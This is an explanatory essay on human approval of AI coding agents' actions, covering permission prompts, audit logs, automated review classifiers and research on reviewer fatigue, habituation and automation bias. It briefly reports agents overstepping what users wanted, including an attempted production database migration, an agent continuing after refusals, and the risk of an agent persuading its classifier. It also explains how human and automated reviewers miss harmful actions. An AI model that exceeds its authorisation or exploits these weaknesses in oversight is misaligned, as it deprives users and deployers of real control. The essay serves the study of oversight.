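# Do Human Approvals of AI Actions Count When the Reviewer Was Not Paying Attention?

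## How people approve the actions of AI agents

Human approval of AI actions is a safeguard in which an AI system waits for a person to say yes or no before it acts. It applies mainly to AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses the steps towards it and uses tools to carry them out, such as by editing files, sending requests over the internet or changing records. Users can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but by the time they see an agent's bad step, the agent may already have taken it, so companies that build agents commonly require a person to approve the riskier steps. This safeguard assumes that the person looks at the step before answering, but people who answer such requests all day are often tired or busy, and some click by habit.

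It is easiest to see how approval works in coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, because their makers publish the details. OpenAI (2026) describes them as systems that review code, run commands and operate development tools, work that people used to do directly. The developer states the goal ("fix this bug"), and the agent chooses the commands. Well-known products include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent features of Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.

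An approval gate is the point at which an agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. A permission prompt is the message that shows the person one proposed action, and the reviewer is the person who answers it. With coding agents, the reviewer is usually the agent's user, though an organisation can give the task to someone else. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets up the gate.

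An approval gate of this kind sits outside the language model. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. Instructions to the model can influence what it attempts but not what the program allows. Developers who build their own software on the same agent can leave a request open indefinitely, and Anthropic states that execution stays paused until an answer comes back. The action therefore goes ahead only if the reviewer approves it, which is why the quality of that approval matters so much.

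### One approval, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check a software change. The agent proposes the command `npm test`, which runs the project's automated tests.

The program first checks each proposal against its rules, and many proposals never reach a person. Claude Code doesn't ask before running commands that only list, read or search files. Codex works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, where by default it may read files, edit them and run commands. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it must ask before it edits files outside the working folder or runs a command that needs the network. The reviewer sees only the remaining proposals, and many of those are still mundane.

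The program then shows the prompt. In Anthropic's example, it has the title "Bash command" (Bash is the program that executes typed commands), the short description "Run the test suite", and below that the command itself. The prompt also includes a notice that the command requires approval, followed by the question "Do you want to proceed?" The agent submits the description along with the command, so a reviewer who reads only the description is trusting the agent's account of what the command does.

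In this example, the reviewer can answer yes, yes with no further questions about commands of the same form, yes with a switch to automated review, or no. The reviewer can also press a key to attach a comment to a plain yes or no. Other products phrase the choice differently. In VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, Microsoft tells users to review the command, file or destination and then choose "Allow Once" or "Skip".

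People press the same key to approve an agent's request, but how carefully they read it first varies a good deal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. These are self-reports, so the share who read carefully is probably smaller than 47.7%.

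If the reviewer approves a command, it runs. If the reviewer refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues, but a refusal without a comment in the main conversation stops the agent. A refusal applies only to the action on the screen, not to the agent's broader plan. One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that Codex kept working after several refusals, and that they could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

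The last step is the log entry.

### What the log keeps and what it leaves out

An organisation has a central record of approvals only if the deployer sets one up. Codex can export a record of each decision, including whether the action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration, but this export is off by default. Claude Code exports its events once someone configures a destination for them.

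Claude Code emits an event whenever a person or an automated process decides on a proposed action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the event records the tool's name, an identifier for that call, a timestamp, the decision (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. If the user is signed in with a Claude account, it also includes their email address and account number. If the deployer connects through a direct API key or one of the large cloud providers, the event identifies only the installation and the session, unless the deployer adds names.

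The value for the answer's origin separates human clicks from automatic decisions, though not perfectly. In an ordinary terminal session, the same value marks both a yes at a prompt and the choice to allow file edits for the rest of the session, which is a much larger permission. Later edits allowed by that choice have a different value, "config", as do actions that company policy allows and actions that the program treats as inherently safe. The event does not show which of these reasons applied. Someone who reads the log a month later can tell that a person answered a prompt at 15:20 and that nobody answered one at 15:25, but may need other records to find out why no answer was needed.

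By default, Claude Code's log entry shows that the user accepted a shell command but not which command it was. Deployers can turn on a setting that records the command's text, though Anthropic advises caution because commands can contain sensitive material. Claude Code can also record how long each action waited for a permission decision, but only in a separate trace, a beta feature that is off by default. That trace is the closest the product comes to recording decision time, the time between the appearance of a prompt and the reviewer's answer. Without it, analysts have to estimate decision time. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses traces of coding agents, calculated the unexplained delay around each Codex command, but cautioned that the figure is an upper bound on all waiting around the call, "not a direct approval measurement".

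The decision event has no field for whether anyone read the prompt, and this would be hard to record because reading requires no keystroke. A typed comment would suggest some thought, but comments are optional and the event has no field for them either.

### Ways of asking less often

Approval prompts interrupt people, and users approve 97% of them in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Agent developers have therefore built several ways to ask for approval less often.

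The simplest way to approve an agent's actions is a standing permission rule, with which a person answers a whole class of requests in advance. Claude Code has allow rules, deny rules and rules that force a prompt. Deny rules override the other two and, according to Anthropic, apply even in the mode that skips prompts. A reviewer who picks "don't ask again" for a command creates an allow rule for all future sessions in the same project. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* lists three lifetimes for such a rule: the current session, the current project, or always.

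What the user has approved then depends on how broad the rule is. In Claude Code, an asterisk stands for any text, so a rule for `git log *` lets the agent look through a project's history, while `git *` lets it do anything the version-control program git can do, including deletion. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered an entire interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Users who write such a rule approve commands that nobody has seen, because the agent has not written them yet.

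An automated classifier can review individual actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Almost everything else goes to a second language model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and its descriptions of the commands to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, although a human reviewer does get the descriptions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands review back to the person.

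The classifier also makes mistakes. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the complete system let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. So a classifier that replaces the human reviewer must still determine what the user's earlier approval covered.

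OpenAI's counterpart for Codex is called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by the tool's developers, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review checked them instead and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

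In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Microsoft similarly says in VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* that its model-based risk assessment can make mistakes and does not replace the user's judgment. If users follow this advice, they will answer fewer prompts than before, and those prompts will concern the more dangerous actions.

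The remaining alternative is to let the agent work and review the results afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 52.3% of practitioners said they do this. It works well for ordinary code, because version-control software keeps earlier versions of every file, so a developer can compare versions and reverse changes. Organisations can use logs in a similar way. When security software at OpenAI raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reviews the original request, the approval decisions and the results, then sends its analysis to the security team. In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted their own tools to keep lasting logs of this sort. But a later review comes too late for actions that can't be undone.

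### An invented example

In an invented case, a developer spends three hours working with a coding agent. Some of the work affects the live database that the company's customers are using, so the developer has followed the usual advice and kept manual approval on. The developer approves 180 commands, an average of one a minute. Nearly all of them are dull, such as running tests, installing a package or restarting a service.

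In the 140th prompt, which is 60 words long, the agent proposes to delete a table in the live database. The developer approves the deletion 1.5 seconds after the prompt appears, and the command runs. The developer would have had to read 40 words a second to finish the prompt in that time.

The case is plausible. Anthropic's internal record of agent misbehaviour includes an attempt to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. On the 0-to-10 scale the company used to grade harm in real sessions, its example of a 7 was deleting rows from a production database.

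Suppose also that the developer's employer had switched on every optional log. The records would then contain the command, the time, the developer's account, an "accept" that came from a person at a prompt, and a wait of 1.5 seconds. These records are accurate, but they fit several explanations. The developer may have pressed the key without looking, or read the first line and assumed the rest. Or the developer may have expected this command, because the table was obsolete and deleting it had been the plan since the morning. Does the approval count, and if so, for what?

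## What it can mean for an approval to count

The developer's approval, given after 1.5 seconds, caused the agent to run the deletion command. Whether it counted for more than that depends on what an approval is for. People rely on approvals for at least four purposes: to give the agent permission, to check the action for errors, to make someone answerable for it, and to satisfy a rule that requires human review. A rested person who reads a short, clear prompt usually achieves all four at once, but the differences between them matter when the person stops reading.

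### Four senses of counting

An approval gives permission when someone with the right to decide about an action understands what it is and freely lets the agent take it. Permission concerns what the agent is entitled to do, which is different from what the software lets it do. If a developer approves a prompt to delete a database table, believing that it is about restarting a service, the software still deletes the table, but the developer hasn't given permission to delete it. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about a mismatch of this kind, in which the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected when approving the action. A developer with no authority over the live database can't give permission to delete its tables either, however carefully they read the prompt.

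An approval is a check when the reviewer's answer depends on whether the action is sound. The reviewer has to look for problems, be able to recognise them, and refuse the action if they find one. A reviewer who would have approved any action has checked nothing, even if this one was fine. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly says that a decision is in effect automated if people accept a system's output mainly because a system produced it.

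An approval makes someone answerable when it entitles others to ask that person to explain and justify the action. The idea comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, summarise his definition of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which may question and judge the actor, with consequences to follow. The forum could be a manager, a customer or a court. A person can be answerable without being to blame, because they may be able to justify the action.

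An approval counts under a rule requiring human review when it meets the rule's conditions. The approval step in Claude Code requires only a keypress. A cautious company might also require a second engineer's approval or a waiting period. Some statutes require a person's involvement to be meaningful, and a keypress alone may not meet that requirement.

Farrag and Saber found a product designed so that users can be answerable for suggestions they haven't checked. They compared the documentation of four coding agents with the terms of service that govern such tools. The terms of one tool, Cursor, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet Cursor's documentation describes a feature that evaluates them itself and records the result as an approval. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether a user had done the required checking.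 It is hard to prove this way that something doesn't exist, and other readers refuted five of the eight claims of absence they retested from the study, but this one remains in the revised version.

### Consent as authorisation and consent as procedure

Medical ethics faced a similar problem decades before AI agents existed, because patients also sign forms they haven't read. The bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argued in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that people use "informed consent" to mean two quite different things.

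One way an approval can count is as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives one when they substantially understand a proposal, are substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorise a professional to go ahead. A patient who merely submits to the doctor's orders has assented to the treatment without authorising it. A person who authorises something also takes on some responsibility for what follows, and must understand that they are doing so.

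The other sense of consent is what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, meaning any consent that satisfies the institution's rules. Those rules mostly govern the people who ask for consent, for example by listing what a doctor must disclose, because an institution can monitor a disclosure more easily than a patient's state of mind.

Autonomous authorisation and effective consent can each occur without the other. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, a 19-year-old gives a kidney to her injured twin after long thought and detailed discussion, in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is 21. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. They found the reverse in a North Carolina statute, under which a signed form could be valid consent even if the patient hadn't understood it, as long as a reasonable person would have.

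Both situations arise with approval gates. Giving permission requires something like autonomous authorisation, while satisfying a review rule corresponds to effective consent. A developer who clicks "approve" without looking is in the same position as the North Carolina patient. Carol's position is like that of a developer who knows exactly which table to delete and why, but whose company also requires a second engineer's approval.

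Faden and Beauchamp thought that institutions should judge their consent rules by how well they produce autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, the better set of rules yields more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer signatures that authorise nothing. They allowed departures from this ideal, for instance where a requirement would harm patients or make care much less efficient, but put the burden of proof on whoever defends the departure. The same standard can apply to an approval gate. A gate that prompts for every test run will collect many keypresses that authorise nothing, and removing those prompts could be an improvement even from the standpoint of consent.

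*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorisation as the test of consent in clinical research and proposes fairness between the parties instead. If we applied this to agents, an unread approval might still give permission, provided that the prompt was clear and the user had a fair chance to read it. This view has some merit, because an agent has to be able to act on a yes, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that a system can't observe its user's mind and can only estimate what the user intends.

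But the fairness argument works best when the user's own files are at stake. A patient's consent mainly protects the patient, while a reviewer who approves an agent's actions is often protecting other people, such as the customers whose records are in the database. Even if the exchange between the developer and the agent is fair, those customers still need the reviewer to check the action.

### What a reviewer needs in order to check

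In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assumed that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They argued that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a stop button that doesn't work can't provide. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which step would prevent it. Self-control means the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

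A working approval gate gives the reviewer narrow causal power. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial monitoring" for setups where a person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. They consider this a crucial safety role, but one that may be especially vulnerable to fatigue, excessive trust in the machine and lack of courage. A reviewer who attaches a comment to a refusal has somewhat more influence.

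Fatigue, distraction and indifference don't affect a reviewer's causal power, because the "no" key still works. Fatigue mainly defeats self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that severely sleep-deprived people lack self-control, and add that exhausted people may also fail to have sufficient epistemic access. Distraction can defeat the same two conditions. In one of their examples, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. A reviewer in that state doesn't know what the prompt contains. Indifference defeats fitting intentions, because an indifferent reviewer could read and understand the command but isn't willing to make the effort.

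A fast answer doesn't prove that any of these conditions failed. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and presses the stop button within a split second, and they count this as a self-controlled decision. A developer who was expecting the deletion might recognise the table's name well within 1.5 seconds. The conditions also come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on context. A glance may be adequate oversight of `npm test` but not of a deletion in a live database.

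Sterz and colleagues then argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer too exhausted to have self-control is neither effective nor responsible, while an ill-intentioned reviewer can be fully responsible but useless as a check.

The indifferent reviewer is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge, and a reviewer who couldn't be bothered to read the command knows nothing about it. Taken literally, their definition implies that this reviewer isn't responsible for the deletion, which seems wrong. The natural fix is to consider the reviewer's earlier choice. The reviewer knew a prompt was waiting, could have read it and decided not to, and is therefore responsible for that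 decision and at least for the harm anyone could have foreseen from it. The same reasoning applies to an exhausted reviewer who could have stopped an hour earlier.

People's sense of responsibility seems to depend on similar conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. People who feel less responsible are no less answerable, because an employer or a court can still ask them for an explanation.

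Sometimes the problem is the volume of work. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish authority, the formal right to make a decision, from capacity, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision does and how it could fail. When nobody has both, they call it a responsibility vacuum. They argue that this becomes unavoidable once agents produce decisions much faster than a person can verify them, if the organisation still wants an individual approval for each and values speed over depth. Suppose our developer needs three minutes to verify a command properly, and the agent proposes 60 commands an hour. The developer can properly verify at most 20 of them.

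The argument is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar don't measure where the limit lies. It also only partly fits the invented case, because the gate has no time limit. The developer could have spent three minutes on the deletion and rushed the test runs. But if the employer expected 60 approvals an hour, the developer had authority over more actions than they could review properly, and the employer should answer for that.

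### Five hard cases

In each of these cases the reviewer or the rule lets the action through.

| Case | Does it give permission? | Is it a check? | Is someone answerable? | Does it satisfy a review rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive reviewer makes a mistake | Usually | Yes, but the check failed | Yes | Yes |
| An inattentive reviewer happens to be right | No, unless the reviewer gave it earlier | No | Yes | If a keypress is enough |
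| A user knowingly decides not to read | Yes, within limits | No | Yes | If a keypress is enough |
| A careful reviewer can't understand the command | Doubtful | No | Yes, though others may share the blame | If the rule doesn't require understanding |
| A careful standing rule later admits a harmful action | Only within the scope the user understood | Of the rule, not of the action | Yes, for the rule | If advance approval is enough |

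An attentive reviewer can understand an action but misjudge its effects, or can misunderstand what the action is. If the developer reads the command, knows that it will delete the customer table and wrongly believes that nobody uses that table any more, the decision is bad but the developer has still given permission, because Faden and Beauchamp's standard is substantial understanding, which requires much less than knowing everything. If the developer misreads the name and thinks it is a test table, the permission is much more doubtful, because the mistake is about what the action is. Both reviews satisfy an ordinary review rule, which requires the developer to check the command but not to reach the correct result.

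An inattentive reviewer who happens to be right is the most likely to mislead an organisation. If one proposed action in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unseen will be right 99.5% of the time. Anyone who judges approvals by their outcomes will think the reviewer is doing excellent work, although all of the safety came from the agent. An action approved this way may still have been authorised earlier. If the developer told the agent that morning to delete the obsolete table, that instruction authorised the deletion, and the later keypress only let it run.

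A user who knowingly decides not to read has a better claim to have given permission than one who clicks by habit. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all decisions about treatment. By the same reasoning, a user may let the agent choose commands, as long as they understand what they are delegating and that they are responsible for it, much as someone who signs an unread contract accepts the risk of its terms. But a user who wants a bug fixed and approves the prompts without reading them has probably not authorised the agent to delete the company's data, and they can't waive protections that exist for the customers. It is also hard to tell from behaviour alone which users have decided to delegate. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

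Attention doesn't help much if the reviewer can't understand the command. A reviewer may spend two minutes on a long chain of shell commands and still have no idea whether they are safe. This reviewer has self-control and good intentions but lacks epistemic access, so the approval is not a check. Chiodo and colleagues classify incomprehensible output as a failure at the interface between human and machine, separate from human failures such as fatigue.

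The problem may be common. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the people interviewed described partial understanding or none. People tend to overestimate their own understanding, so the interviews are probably more accurate.

A reviewer who knows they don't understand an action should refuse to approve it or ask for an explanation. If they approve it anyway, they resemble the user who chose not to read, and they will have to explain why they approved. But the deployer who put them in that position may deserve more of the blame. Farrag and Saber draw on Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator is held responsible for a failure despite having had limited control.

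With a standing rule, the approval and the action can be weeks apart. A developer carefully considers a rule that allows all Python commands and accepts it because the agent needs to run tests. Three weeks later, the agent runs a Python script that deletes customer records. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) accepts that people can authorise a procedure instead of each decision, but only within the scope they declared, and adds that a delegation still being in place doesn't show that the authorisation continues. The scope of this rule is ambiguous because its text covers every Python command, while the developer had tests in mind. The software enforces the text, but permission in Faden and Beauchamp's sense extends only as far as the developer's understanding. The developer is still answerable for accepting such a broad rule.

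*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a little evidence on how often standing rules let such actions through. In the study, people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. In the group that set rules in advance, 148 of these excessive actions went ahead, 15 automatically under an "allow" rule and 133 after a person approved them at a prompt. This doesn't show that "allow" rules are safe, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, leaving few "allow" rules that could let excessive actions through.

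Outside the laboratory, people probably put less thought into many standing rules than went into the one in this case. In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, though that sample is tiny.

None of the five cases gets the same answer in every column, so "was the approval valid?" is four questions, and evidence that settles one may not help settle the others. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that an approval based on direct inspection and one based only on a passing automated test leave identical records. An organisation that offers such a record as proof that somebody checked has shown only that it followed its procedure. In the developer's case, the keypress satisfied the gate and made the developer answerable for the deletion. It was a check only if the developer understood the command during those 1.5 seconds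 and would have refused a wrong one. If they didn't, any permission to delete the table must have come from something they decided earlier.

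## Fatigue, habituation, complacency and other kinds of inattention

The developer may well have been tired by the 140th prompt, but a rested developer could have approved the deletion just as blindly. People who answer many prompts tend to stop looking closely at them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this problem as "approval fatigue". The name is a little misleading, because tiredness is only one cause. Psychologists described most of the others long before AI agents existed, and several affect people who are alert and trying hard.

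### Long watches and tired reviewers

The oldest experiments are about keeping watch. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his experiment. Watchers saw a line like a clock hand move in regular steps on a plain white background, and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

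Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging the watchers to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may miss more signals because they have become harder to tell from the background, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher may want stronger evidence before reporting anything, which is a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion also produces fewer false alarms, so in principle researchers can tell which has happened. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 42 studies, found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of conditions.

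Thomson and colleagues later objected that watchers in modern experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can't fall much further, which makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity. They ran an experiment with decoys that drew more false alarms, and when they compared responses to targets and decoys alone, the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think rejecting all of them goes too far. Some newer analyses point instead to lapses, in which the watcher doesn't respond at all.

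Mackworth's curve doesn't apply directly to the developer, who had been answering prompts for two hours and twenty minutes when the deletion came up. Mackworth's double jump was over in an instant, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over a watch when the signals stay visible. Mackworth's watchers also missed signals by doing nothing, whereas a reviewer who does nothing leaves the agent paused, so a lapse at an approval gate does harm only if the reviewer also presses the key to approve.

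Lack of sleep is a more direct threat to attention. Klein and Feltmate report that even partial sleep loss has moderate to large effects on a simple reaction-time test, which can detect them in three minutes.

"Decision fatigue", the idea that making many decisions wears out the ability to make good ones, has weaker support. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of Israeli parole hearings, is the best-known evidence for it. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Critics replied that the cases weren't heard in random order and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. A related theory holds that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories published a joint test of that theory with more than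 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. People may still get tired of deciding, but this evidence is a poor basis for discounting the 140th approval just because of the 139 before it.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a decreased response to something a person has encountered repeatedly, and it doesn't require tiredness. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues designed an experiment to separate habituation from fatigue. On five consecutive days, they scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people looking at 260 images a day, for three seconds each. The images included 20 security warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed in appearance, and each warning appeared four times a day. The images also included pictures of ordinary software, some of them new every day. The new pictures served as a baseline, because tired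 participants would have paid less attention to them too.

Participants' eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. The researchers' statistical model gives a loss of about 0.25 of these fixations with each repetition, or 0.76 over a day's four showings. On average, attention recovered by 0.37 fixations by the next morning, about half of the day's loss. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of an earlier brain-imaging study, which found a "dramatic drop" in visual processing after only the second exposure.

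Rating the severity of warnings in a scanner isn't much like working, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own phones, fewer than five a day on average. Even at that rate, they heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went by, though the decline was much slower among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Asking less often is therefore unlikely to cure habituation by itself, since five prompts a day is already far below what a coding agent can produce.

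An older experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues review, is closer to the developer's situation. Users answered the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when the researchers then changed its contents, only 14% noticed immediately. Permission prompts for `npm test` and for deleting a table also differ only in the command. A red background or a small animation might get the developer to look at the box again, but it wouldn't help them understand it.

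### Rare targets

Most of the actions an agent proposes are fine, and this alone makes the bad ones easier to miss. The founding experiment on this effect, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, used an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the prevalence of targets (the share of images containing one) from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that images in screening tasks stay in view until the expert moves on, unlike the fleeting signals in vigilance experiments. Permission prompts also stay in view, so this research probably applies to approval gates better than Mackworth's does.

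The effect also appears among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so spread out that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

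Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. But they point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

Their figures also illustrate the distinction between sensitivity and criterion. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of cancers and healthy cases that readers flag, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory (H = 88%, F = 27%) and about 1.4 in the clinic (H = 70%, F = 20%). The criterion, −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is higher when readers are more reluctant to flag a case, was about −0.3 in the laboratory and +0.2 in the clinic. So the radiologists seem to have been more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic, and perhaps also somewhat worse at recognising one.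 These are rough calculations from 50 cancers, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

Agents may propose harmful actions about as rarely as targets appeared when Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of them. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer refused roughly 1% of the actions it checked, which matches that prevalence, though a refusal doesn't prove that an action was harmful.

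Researchers have proposed several reasons for the misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the misses to motor habit, with people giving the usual answer before they finish searching. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to mind wandering. These explanations are compatible. Motor habit is the most worrying at an approval gate, because the usual answer there is yes.

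Remedies have mostly disappointed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. It gave searchers bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on their answers, but it also raised the number of false alarms. Deployers should therefore not count on a five-second delay on the approve button to solve this problem, although it might stop a reflexive keypress.

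### Trusting the agent too much

Complacency and automation bias both arise from trust in a machine that usually works. A complacent reviewer checks less than the situation requires, while a reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's output in place of their own judgement, even when evidence against it is in plain view. Suppose the agent describes the deletion as "Remove unused test table", but the command names the live customer table. A complacent developer doesn't look at the command, but one with automation bias may look at it and still accept the description.

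In the classic complacency experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people carried out simulated flying tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but they did well when monitoring the engines was their only task.

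In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simulated flight to study automation bias. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only their instruments. Participants without the aid monitored better. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

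In their 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions didn't prevent automation bias. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Most people use coding agents under those conditions.

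The evidence about AI agents is newer and more limited. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper draws on other people's research, cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are reasonable shortcuts, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Approval gates always follow this order, because the prompt opens with the agent's proposal.

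Over months, reviewers who trust an AI can also lose the skills they need to check it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation, in which an operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over from a machine as it does more of the work. A developer who hasn't written a database command for a year might read the deletion carefully and still miss the problem.

### Distraction and overload

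Coding agents usually ask for permission when they reach the action that needs it, even if the developer is in the middle of an email. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, tested how much this timing matters. They taught 24 people which software permissions were malicious, made them pass a quiz, and then had them judge a series of permission warnings, sometimes while holding a seven-digit code in memory. Participants disregarded 22.92% of the warnings that arrived while they were holding the code, 8.80% of those that arrived just after they had recalled it, and 7.41% of those that arrived when they had no code to remember. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so for these participants, waiting until the other task was finished removed nearly all of the increase in disregarded warnings.

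In an online follow-up, the researchers showed 856 people a message from Google's Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software. They tested nine different moments, some during a task and some between tasks. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), a press release from the researchers' university, BYU, reports that up to 90% disregarded the message at the worst moments. That figure doesn't carry over to agents, because ignoring an offer to clean up a computer is less serious than approving a dangerous command, but timing probably matters for agents too. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent's user has to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal.

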